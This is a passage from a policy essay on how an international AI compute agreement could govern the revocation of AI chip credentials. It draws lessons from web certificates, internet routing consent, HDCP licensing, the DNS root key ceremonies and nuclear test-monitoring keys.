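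The web has a similar system. *RFC 8555* (Barnes, 2019) describes a protocol for obtaining and revoking website certificates automatically. The issuer must check that whoever signed a revocation request was entitled to make it. Pinter, in *Revocation via ACME using pre-signed artifact*, notes that anyone who has proved control of every website named in the certificate may request revocation. Anyone with the certificate's secret key can also sign a request.

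Several customers of a certificate issuer may share a key, so a false report that the key was stolen could take all their websites offline. If the person reporting the theft cannot show that they have the key, and the issuer has no other evidence, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lets the issuer revoke only that person's own certificates. Under a similar rule for chips, a state with an unproven suspicion could cancel its own credentials but nobody else's.

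A signed revocation request is stronger evidence of a compromised key for a chip than for a website. A website's owner has the secret key, so the request may come from the owner or a thief, but a chip's owner never sees the device key. Web requests must also include a fresh number from the issuer, so the sender must still have the key. If chip requests used a fixed statement instead, a researcher who extracted chip 4471's key could sign it once, publish the result and destroy the key.

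The agreement would have to specify what counts as proof that a credential should be revoked. Mozilla's *Let's Encrypt* records a large issuer's failure to revoke certificates with compromised keys within 24 hours. One participant argued that a request signed with the key and marked "key compromise" was itself evidence. Automation also matters because of the number of keys involved. According to *Question re*, a thread on the Let's Encrypt forum, the issuer had active certificates for about 200 million keys, far too many to handle by email.

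This kind of proof has a narrow use. A state that is cheating with a stolen key will not publish proof against itself, so someone else has to obtain the key first. An intelligence agency that learns of the theft from an intercepted message cannot sign the proof, because it does not have the key. The proof also does not cover breaches of the treaty, which do not require a stolen key.

It also fails for any key that someone legitimately holds outside a chip, such as the factory's intermediate key, because the maker's government could order it to sign the statement. If the maker keeps copies of device keys, it could also produce valid proofs against all 200,000 of the host state's chips in an afternoon. Each chip should therefore generate its own device key, and a proof of theft should entitle the owner to a new key before the chip's licence runs out.

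### Consent from the party losing the credential

Heilman, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *From the Consent of the Routed*, proposed a remedy for the misbehaving internet address authorities that some of them had described a year earlier. An authority could no longer revoke a certificate, or remove addresses from it, without either getting consent or setting off an alarm:

1. The certificate's holder collects signed consent files from everyone further down the chain who would lose addresses, then signs its own.
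2. The authority deletes or replaces the certificate and publishes the consent files at the same time.
3. Network operators' software compares the new records with the old ones. If addresses have disappeared without consent, it raises an alarm.

The authority can still act alone in an emergency, such as a theft. The alarm doesn't reverse the revocation, but operators can keep using the older records while they call one another to find out what happened.

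Two more changes make the check hard to evade. First, certificates no longer expire. Each authority publishes a signed list of everything that is valid, and if it fails to renew the list, the entries become "stale" instead of invalid, so it cannot quietly revoke a certificate by letting it lapse. Second, each list includes a fingerprint of the previous one, and operators compare fingerprints, which exposes an authority that shows different records to different people.

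Some alarms include signed records that prove the authority's misconduct even to someone who distrusts the operator raising the alarm. An alarm about a missing file does not prove misconduct, because the authority may have withheld the file or the connection may have failed.

Heilman and colleagues built a monitoring tool and ran it on real records from late 2013 and early 2014. In December 2013, lists at the Latin American registry expired by mistake, and 4,217 of the roughly 20,000 authorised routes worldwide lost their protection. In January 2014, an overwritten certificate invalidated the authorisation of a Nigerian network. The tool detected both events, but without consent files it could not distinguish an agreed change from an abuse.

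Asking for consent seemed to add little work. Heilman and colleagues counted 4,443 changes and revocations in about three months, excluding one reorganisation in which the European registry replaced 3,336 records. Of the 4,443, 80% were renewals, which their design makes unnecessary, and at most 230 would have needed consent. Revoking a certificate at the bottom of the chain would have required consent from 1.6 networks on average, and from three or fewer in 93% of cases. The most required would have been 98, and in a model of the fully deployed system, one certificate covered 1,073 networks. They consider needing so many consents an advantage, since a certificate that many networks depend on should be hard to revoke.

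Consent would be easy to get for many chip revocations too. An owner whose key has been stolen wants a new one, and an owner scrapping old chips has no reason to object. But a host state conducting a forbidden training run will refuse. If it could veto the revocation, requiring consent would protect states that violate the agreement at least as well as those that comply.

In the design by Heilman and colleagues, a refusal to consent only marks the revocation as contested, and the same principle could apply to chips. If both the owner and the host state consented, one more signature might be enough. If either refused, the order would need the full number of signatures and have to pass the other safeguards. The owner's consent alone would not be enough, because the US government could order an American cloud company to give up the credentials of its chips in Malaysia.

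If a forger uses a stolen factory key to certify 500 hidden chips, the forger controls 500 of the keys whose consent the rule requires, so the revocation would count as contested even if every genuine owner agreed to it. Investigators would have to check who refused. Refusals from 500 chips that nobody has ever seen would suggest forgery, while refusals from well-known data centres would suggest a political dispute.

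If the home state stopped renewing licences, an alarm would alert other governments, but the host state's chips would still stop running when their licences expired. A chip cannot keep using an expired licence the way an operator can keep using an old record after an alarm.

### Public logs

A public log would make such alarms possible for chips. Several states would keep copies, and each entry would include a fingerprint of the previous entry. A chip would accept a licence or revocation order only if, say, three of five log keepers had signed to confirm that it was in the log. This check would delay a justified revocation by minutes.

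A log makes a disguised revocation easier to recognise, though it does not prevent one. If the home state quietly stopped renewing licences, the host state could show that its 200,000 chips were in last week's entries but not this week's, while other countries' chips were in both. The log would also record the difference in reissue times that can reveal a false claim of theft.

A log would also help with missing chips. Petrie and colleagues found that a state would have difficulty proving it had not secretly issued a licence. If chips rejected every unlogged licence, the absence of an entry would be good evidence that the state had not issued a usable one, as long as fewer than three log keepers were dishonest.

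Logs could reveal how many chips a state has and when it uses them, though entries could identify chips by codes that only inspectors can interpret. Three log keepers could also block an order by refusing to record it. An entry that appears before the order takes effect warns the offender, so the keepers could record only a fingerprint of the order at first and publish the text a few days later.

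### Grounds, notice and appeal

A licensing contract for consumer electronics has a detailed procedure for contested revocations. HDCP is a system that encrypts video on its way from, for example, a disc player to a television. Each device has its own set of keys, and Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) allows their revocation on only three grounds:

- the same keys have turned up in more than one device;
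- someone has lost, stolen or disclosed them;
- the US National Security Agency, a court or another competent authority requires it.

A manufacturer's breach of contract is not a ground for revocation. The company that runs the system can sue for damages or end the contract, but it cannot disable the devices already in people's homes. A compute agreement could likewise allow revocation for compromised credentials but not for a breach. It would have to drop the third ground, because a host state would be unlikely to accept revocation at the request of a foreign intelligence agency.

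The manufacturer gets 15 business days' notice, with reasons, and can object in a sworn statement. The dispute then goes to an arbitrator, who decides only whether one of the grounds applies. The party seeking revocation has to prove that one does. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about four months. In an emergency, a court can order revocation before the arbitrator has decided. (None of this helps if the master key leaks, as CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* suggests may have happened.)

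Notice is a good defence against a surprise shutdown at the start of a crisis. It gives the host state time to object and a hospital time to move its work elsewhere. But it also delays a justified revocation for the whole notice period. Fifteen business days is 21 calendar days, almost long enough for the 500 hidden H100s to finish their forbidden run. Contested orders could require notice, except where there is proof of theft or the owner consents.

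Chips could enforce a notice period through their licences. If the office issued each seven-day licence 14 days before it started, an owner would always hold licences covering the next 14 to 21 days. This would not work with Petrie's security blocks, which lose their licences when the power fails.

An appeal heard before the shutdown has the same drawback as notice. An appeal heard afterwards adds no delay, but the chips are idle while the owner waits, so compensation matters. Under the HDCP contract, if an emergency revocation was wrong, the company either reverses it or pays up to $25 a device. Its total liability cannot exceed the manufacturer's annual fee of $15,000, which would cover 600 devices at $25 each.

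Deposits for AI chips would need a different scale. If a chip earns $2 an hour (an invented figure), stopping 200,000 of them for 28 days costs about $270 million. The agreement could require states that sign a contested order to deposit that sum and forfeit it if they lose the appeal. The deposit might discourage states from revoking credentials over a trade quarrel, but a government on the brink of war would probably think it cheap.

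### A weekly cap

Britain already limits how many commands can reach its smart meters, which reduces the danger that Anderson and Fuloria warned about. A central company relays the commands, and SECCo's *Threshold Anomaly Detection* requires it to count each type of command, for each energy company and in total. According to SECCo's *Solution Document and Legal Text*, the central company holds any commands above the threshold instead of sending them on. SECCo's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) says the sender then gets an email.

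This can contain an attacker who has hacked an energy company, but it may not stop one who controls the central company. A cap on chip revocations would therefore be more reliable if the chips enforced it.

Chips could enforce a cap on revocations if each received a list of the chips losing their credentials. The holders would renew licences with the single weekly message described earlier, which covers every chip except those on an attached list. Chips would accept the message only if the list had added no more than 4,000 chips from any one state since the previous week. If the list exceeded that cap, no licences would be renewed, including those for the signers' own chips. Signing several different short lists would not get round the cap, because a chip could renew its licence using any message whose list omitted it.

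At 4,000 chips a week, or 2% of the fleet, disabling all of the host state's 200,000 chips would take 50 weeks. After four weeks, 184,000 chips would still be working, and after half a year, 96,000. That leaves time for negotiations, an appeal or a change of government.

| Cap per week | 500 forged chips | One data centre of 20,000 chips | National fleet of 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 week | 20 weeks | 200 weeks |
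| 4,000 | 1 week | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 20,000 | 1 week | 1 week | 10 weeks |

The cap has to apply to each host state separately. Under a worldwide cap of 20,000 chips, or 2% of the maker's 1,000,000, all the revocations could fall on one country and disable its fleet in ten weeks.

A cap barely affects small, justified revocations, such as that of the 500 forged chips, but it seriously delays large ones. If the host state used a data centre of 20,000 H100s for a forbidden run, only 4,000 would stop at the end of each week. Over the five weeks, the data centre could still do about 37 times as much computing as the draft agreement allows for a single training run. As with the limit on repeat suspensions, members could let four of the five holders override the cap.

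Even under a low cap, an attacker can choose which chips to disable. The first 4,000 might be the ones that run the host state's air defences. A cheating state could also try to use up the allowed revocations by reporting its own oldest chips as stolen. Revocations with proof of theft should therefore have a separate cap, high enough to cover real thefts but too low for a maker with copied keys to disable a whole fleet.

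### Reissue after inspection

After a revocation, the owners of genuine chips need new credentials. A right to get them within a fixed time would make a false claim of theft much less useful, because the chips would soon be working again, though it would not prevent a wrongful revocation. This right would not delay a justified revocation, which would already have taken effect. Somebody other than the accuser must be able to sign the new certificates.

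Without good production records, inspectors would have to visit. A team examining 100 chips a day would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to cover the host state's fleet.

Sampling would be much faster. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of newly made chips, and their formula also works for inspections. If n chips are fake and inspectors examine a random fraction p of all the chips, the probability of finding at least one fake is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In a data centre with 500 fakes, a 1% sample would find at least one with probability 0.993. That sample would be 2,000 chips, which would take the same team 20 days to examine.

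A clean sample does not prove that every chip is genuine, since a data centre with only 20 fakes would pass the same test 82% of the time. Inspectors could therefore issue short licences at first and take further samples before each renewal.

### A guaranteed minimum of computing

All these safeguards may fail together if a hostile group obtains enough signatures or steals enough keys. The baseline ruleset described earlier is meant for that situation. It lets a chip do certain work whatever any authority orders, so Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It doesn't delay a justified revocation, but it also lets an offender's chips keep doing that work.

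One form of the guarantee would let any small cluster run freely. Petrie and colleagues argue that this loses little, since criminals can always get small amounts of unrestricted computing elsewhere. But if the maximum were 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement allows to go undeclared, the host state could divide its 200,000 chips into 12,500 clusters. The chips would have to verify that each cluster's outside connection was too slow for the clusters to train one model together.

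Even with slow connections, a developer can build a larger system out of separate models that exchange little data, and the chips running each model would treat it as complete. Petrie and colleagues, who note this possibility, expect the models' smaller size to limit how capable the whole system can become.

The other form would permanently allow programs that the authorities have signed as safe. If they signed most popular models, chips that only run finished models might never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

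A state that could approve its own programs could escape the agreement, so approval would need signatures from several states. Those states would have to be very cautious, because they could not withdraw an approval if someone later found a dangerous use for the model. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler fallback that reduces a chip's performance regardless of what it runs. A hospital could still use a slower chip, but a state with enough slow chips could continue a forbidden training run.

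## Could an international body hold the root key?

Nvidia holds the root key for its own chips today, and a voting rule has no effect on a chip that accepts only its maker's signature. To share the power to revoke, states would need a body to hold a root key and a way to make chips recognise that key. The closest working model is the root key of the internet's domain name system, which volunteers from outside the organisation that owns the key have helped to guard since 2010.

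### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Its top level is a short file called the root zone, which lists the servers for .com, .ru and every other top-level domain. The file carries signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. ICANN, a non-profit incorporated in California, holds the root key and uses it to certify a working key. The American company VeriSign signs the file with that working key.

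The root key sits in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one near Los Angeles. Filip (2023), in *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, counts seven volunteer "crypto officers" for each site and seven more people who can help recover a backup. About four times a year, some of them travel to a signing ceremony, which ICANN records on video. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* (IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root) sets the minimum attendance:

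- three of the site's seven officers, though IANA tries to have a fourth in case one cannot perform the role;
- an administrator who follows a written script, a witness who records any departure from it, and a deputy for each;
- two people to open the safes;
- someone from the operations team and a system administrator;
- an outside auditor and a representative of VeriSign.

That makes 13 people, five of them from outside ICANN's staff. Journalists and members of the public can also attend.

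Three of seven smart cards unlock the device. The cards stay on site in deposit boxes, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* requires two keys to open each box, one from the staff and one from the officer. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the volunteers describes bringing a key and checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags.

The whole key exists inside one device, so this is not threshold signing. The officers take their box keys home, but the cards and devices stay in the United States, and an officer from abroad may need a US visa to attend. The US government could send people with drills to seize the key. The officers would make a seizure very conspicuous, but they could not prevent it. Under a compute agreement, each share would have to stay in the country that held it.

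Travel also takes time. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA expects an emergency ceremony to take place 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. The forbidden run in the earlier example took 500 hidden H100s 22 days, so a three-day delay would be tolerable if the members had already agreed what to sign.

Routine work can continue between ceremonies. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the root key usually certifies enough working keys for three months, and the ceremony of 30 April 2026 covered July to September. If too few officers had attended, ICANN would have had about two months to find a solution.

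But this arrangement leaves a lot of power with the holder of the working key. If somebody decided to remove .ru from the root zone, VeriSign could sign the shortened file with a key that ICANN had already certified, without any officer opening a box. Similarly, if an international body held the root key for chips while the maker kept the intermediate keys, the maker could still revoke chip 4471's certificate without the body's approval, and the body could only replace the maker's keys afterwards. To control revocation, the body must hold the keys that sign revocation orders and licences, not just the root key.

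### Earlier plans to share it

In 2007, the US Department of Commerce still had to authorise every change to the root zone, a role it gave up in 2016. Kuerbis and Mueller's *Securing the Root* (2007), an Internet Governance Project paper, presents the introduction of signatures as a chance to reduce American control without putting a group of governments in charge. Under its plan, several non-governmental operators would each have their own root key and sign their own copy of the root zone file. VeriSign would merge the copies, and a computer could rely on any one of the operators' keys.

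No single operator could then block a change, and the system would survive if one of them failed. However, a rogue operator could alter its copy and mislead every computer that relied on its key. The proposal's remedy was to compare the copies, which should all be identical, before publication. One reader objected that the operators would have little choice but to sign whatever they received. That seems right, because if any signature is enough, one operator's refusal would not block a change. For chips, the equivalent is the reversed default, in which a licence from any one state is enough.

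Under the proposal, the operators would also have international status to limit their liability. This would be useful for a compute body because treaty organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a data centre's owner could not delay a revocation the way Alegeus delayed DigiCert's. The agreement would then have to let owners complain elsewhere, such as to an arbitrator.

In 2008, VeriSign proposed real threshold control, which the Internet Governance Project describes as an "M of N" technique. Each of the twelve organisations that run the internet's root servers would hold part of the key, and any five could authorise a signature. Nine of the twelve were American, including some branches of the US government. Together, the Americans could therefore have signed or blocked anything without foreign help, while the three foreign operators could have done neither. The plan did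 not go ahead.

### Ukraine's request to ICANN

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister asked ICANN to sanction Russia (Fedorov, 2022). Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, have the web certificates issued within them revoked, and shut down the root servers in Russia.

ICANN refused within days. Its letter, which Internetnews.me quotes at length, says that ICANN does not take punitive actions "regardless of the provocations". Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space* summarises ICANN's reasons. ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions, and its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own. It argued that the system could not work if one country could make requests about another's internal operations. It could not carry out the other two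 requests, because independent operators run the root servers and other companies issue the certificates.

ICANN's refusal to disconnect Russia is good evidence that a technical body can stay out of a war, even when the victim of an invasion asks for help. Refusing was easier because ICANN could point to existing rules instead of judging the war. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN. An order from the US government, which does have that power, would have been a much harder test. GlobalSign and the other certificate issuers that cut off Russian customers did so in response to sanctions, rather than a request like Ukraine's.

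A compute body could not be as neutral as ICANN, because it would sometimes have to act against a member. It could come closer by leaving governments to judge breaches of the agreement. Its staff would then have to decide only whether someone had copied a key, a more technical question than who was to blame for a war.

Murphy (2022) reports that 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, backed a separate list of sanctioned domains and addresses for use in humanitarian crises. Network operators could block anything on the list without anyone changing the root.

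### Keys at nuclear test monitoring stations

The test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO) faces a problem closer to that of chips, because its monitoring stations stand on the territory of the states they monitor. The stations sign their data so that a host state cannot alter it undetected. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a public-key system for this purpose in the 1990s, and the organisation now runs one. According to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a notice for a course in April 2026, station operators generate the keys, request certificates and install them, and the organisation's secretariat runs the portal that handles the requests.

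Stations also receive commands, so they need to recognise who sent each one. *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (Herrington, Rembold and colleagues) lists command authentication and remote key changes among the tests for American stations. Remote key changes would be useful for chips too, since inspectors could not visit 200,000 of them every time a key needed replacing.

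Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe a very similar system in more detail. They do not name the organisation, but it monitors the atmosphere, the oceans and vibrations in the earth for governments that distrust one another, so it may well be the same one. Its designers considered threshold signing and rejected it. Several governments preferred a signature method whose keys could not also encrypt messages, and nobody had a practical threshold version of that method. The designers had people do the counting instead:

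1. A team at the station generates the key pair and sends the public key to the centre, with the observers' own signatures.
2. Officials at the centre check those signatures and any other evidence that the observers were there.
3. If at least m of the n officials approve, the certificate authority issues the certificate.

The authority still has an ordinary signing key, so anyone who took over its equipment might be able to bypass the vote. Revocation was also a weak point, because a station with a poor connection might not receive notice that an official had lost their authority, and could go on accepting that person's commands. The designers planned to require more than one person to send the same command, but had not yet built this. By then, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. Staff who understood the system thought it worked, though they disliked the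 extra effort.

Human approval is practical for a few hundred stations, but officials could not examine every AI chip. Host states would also fight the revocation of chip credentials much harder, because it hurts them. If the CTBTO revokes a station's certificate, it loses trustworthy data from that country, which a state planning a nuclear test might welcome. VCDNP's *Governing the Atom Brief 7 CTBTO* (2024) notes that the organisation's policy-making bodies aim for consensus. Consensus may work for technical standards, but it would give the accused state a veto in a dispute over revocation.

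### Moving control away from the maker

Another issuer can certify a chip without replacing the maker's root. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, lets a chip's owner or renter issue its own certificate for the chip's key. Several issuers can do this for the same chip, and each verifier chooses which root to trust. Engineers from AMD, Google, Broadcom and Nvidia contributed to the draft, although Nvidia does not allow alternative certificates on some of its security chips.

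An international body could be one of these issuers. When it first identified chip 4471, it would have to rely on the maker's certificate and any other evidence, such as an inspection. After that it would no longer depend on the maker's keys. If a thief stole the factory's intermediate key a year later, the body could greatly limit the collateral damage by keeping its certificates for the 200,000 genuine chips and refusing to certify the 500 forgeries.

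The specification also offers some protection against a maker that keeps copies of device keys. On chips with the open Caliptra security core, the owner can burn a random value into fuses on delivery, and the chip combines it with a factory secret to derive a new key. Someone who copied only the factory secret could not work out that key. This would not help if the maker and the owner conspired, which is a real possibility for a home state's own data centres.

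But the draft leaves revocation out of scope. It describes certificates that stop matching when the firmware changes, but these work again if the owner restores the old firmware, so cancelling one permanently still requires a revocation list. The draft also covers only proof of identity, so an international body could not stop 4471 by revoking such a certificate.

Requiring a second signature on firmware would give an international body some control over what a chip runs. Caliptra already supports signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. If the body had the owner's role, the maker could not install a hidden restriction in an update without the body's approval. The body could not install firmware alone either, so it could not repair a flaw or remove an existing restriction without the maker.

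Aarne and Petrie's proposal would limit the maker's control the most. They would put approvers' keys into each chip during assembly, so the maker would need the approvers' signatures like anyone else. The states would have to agree on the approvers before production began, and could replace one later only if the chip had a procedure for it.

### Chips already installed

ICANN has just changed the internet's root key on equipment already in use, for only the second time. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the schedule. ICANN published the new key in January 2025, alongside the old one. Computers that update automatically began to trust the new key after seeing it signed by the old key for 30 days. The new key took over on 11 October 2026, and ICANN plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027.

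According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN reported that the switch to the new root key had gone as planned, though it had affected some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a few complaints. An administrator reported undelivered email on servers with older software, and a router's owner said its firmware recognized only the old key. These problems arose despite 21 months' notice, among people who had good reason to want the switch to work.

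A chip maker could hand over control in the same way, by signing the international body's public key with its own and then retiring its own. This could work on chips that keep their trusted key in firmware, but chips with a fingerprint of the maker's key in fuses would need a spare slot. The maker's key would remain valid during the changeover, which would last three months on the internet's schedule, so the home state could still order the maker to use it.

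| Change | Chips already installed | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| The body certifies device keys | Possible, because verifiers can store the certificates | Possible |
| Firmware needs the body's signature | Only if the maker can change the code that checks signatures | Possible |
| Approvers' keys go in at assembly | Too late | Possible |
| The chip needs the body's licence to run | Possible in firmware, but easier to tamper with | Possible in hardware |

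For existing chips, the international body's most realistic step is to issue its own certificates. It could begin without Nvidia's help by collecting the public keys of declared chips and having each chip sign a fresh random number. But it would still have to trust Nvidia's firmware to describe the chip accurately.

### What the maker keeps

Even if a maker gave up every key, other states would still depend on its engineers. When someone finds a flaw in the firmware, the maker is usually the only organisation that can fix it quickly. The maker could take two days or two months to release a good fix, and an international body would find it hard to tell deliberate delay from careful testing. The body could reduce this dependence by employing its own firmware engineers and requiring access to the source code.

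The maker also runs production, so it could make undeclared chips or put a flaw into some of the declared ones. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each major bloc in the factories, sending chips to randomly chosen laboratories for testing, and distributing finished chips at random so that no buyer could collect a compromised batch. If inspectors thoroughly examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

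The hardest problem is a hidden function, such as an off switch built into the circuit. The switch would work without the root key, so transferring the key would not remove it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, and they think a flaw in physical protections could be even harder to spot. They suggest that rival states design the critical parts together and make each other justify every choice. Open designs would make this easier, though states would still need to check that the factory had followed the agreed design.

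*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for security features built into chips. It proposes research on scanning finished chips to check that their circuits match the published design. It also considers separate devices, vetted by both sides, that could monitor existing chips from outside. Their keys would not have to come from the chip maker, which makes them attractive where states cannot trust the chip's designer. However, these devices could not rule out an off switch inside the chip. For verification systems that can also shut chips down, the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

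### Two processors from rival blocs

States that cannot agree on one trusted design could each supply a part. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip supervised by two security processors, each designed and made by a different rival bloc. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock down if their outputs did not match. A bloc would therefore gain nothing by hiding a way around the rules in its own processor. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. With two processors, security might add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

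Locking the chip whenever the two blocs' processors disagree works well against a state that wants to escape the rules, but badly against one that wants to switch off a rival. Either bloc could disable the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so the chip would have two potential hidden off switches instead of one. Letting the chip run when either processor approved would solve this, but an offender could then rely on its own bloc's processor. The designers face the same choice as the states setting a threshold, except that nobody can change the designers' decision after the chip leaves the factory.

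The two processors would also need a casing that both sides trusted, since an attacker could otherwise tamper with the circuit that compares the processors' outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings, each from a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the casings for the other's chips, so that each would want the casings it builds to be strong. They would not extend this to the security processor, because a bloc that built its rival's processor could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

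### A separate list for each state

States could also do without a common root. Each would keep its own list of trusted makers, certificates and chips, and its verifiers would reject reports from anything else. *Hands-off DNS root zone security proposal* suggested something similar for the internet, modeled on electronic passports. Each country signs its own passports, border officers elsewhere decide whose signatures to accept, and no central body can cancel a country's key.

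If a thief copied the intermediate key for 4471's batch, the home state could remove the key from its list the same day, while another state waited for proof and the host state kept accepting the key. The states would not need to vote, and all 200,000 genuine chips would keep running.

But the 500 forged ones would keep running too. Separate lists can support only an agreement in which chips report and governments enforce. The home state could forbid its companies to send valuable models to a data centre that had failed its checks, or stop chip sales to the centre's owner. It could close the data centre if it were in its own territory. But it could not stop a hidden training run abroad, and a host state that did not need foreign customers might not care whether the home state believed its reports.

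Separate lists would be more practical if each chip carried several certificates, because each state could issue its own certificate for 4471 and revoke only that one. A small country might not have the staff to do this and would probably copy a larger country's list. If most countries copied Washington's, a revocation by Washington could exclude a data centre from much of the world market. An international body could reduce this influence by publishing a recommended list with its evidence, much as the 36 veterans wanted for the internet, and letting each state decide whether to follow it.

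### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The United States and China are still far from sharing a key. The channel they agreed on in September 2026 is for AI-related incidents, and November's understanding concerns human control of military decisions. Neither gives a foreign official any power over a chip. The channel might be useful for reporting a stolen key before its credentials are revoked, so that the other government could ask questions first.

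Both governments would have to give something up. The United States would lose some of its influence through Nvidia, at a time when it is using that influence more. China would have to either rely on American chips it could not fully inspect or let foreigners examine Huawei's. An arrangement covering only American chips would leave Chinese chips outside the body's control, so Washington would probably insist on including both.

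For a state without a chip industry, the value of an international root depends on the alternative. If chips would need licences anyway, a body in which several states had to agree would be much safer than an office in the home state. The importing state might get a vote, or a share of one, and its technicians could help monitor the factories. But it would still be vulnerable if the major powers agreed with each other. The United States and China might both prefer that nobody else trained advanced models, and a threshold designed to protect them from each other would not stop them from jointly revoking the credentials of a third country's chips.

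An importing state could end up worse off than it is now. If Malaysia accepted an international licence, several foreign governments acting together could, for the first time, switch off the chips in its data centres. Malaysia might reasonably ask for a guaranteed right to buy more chips in return.
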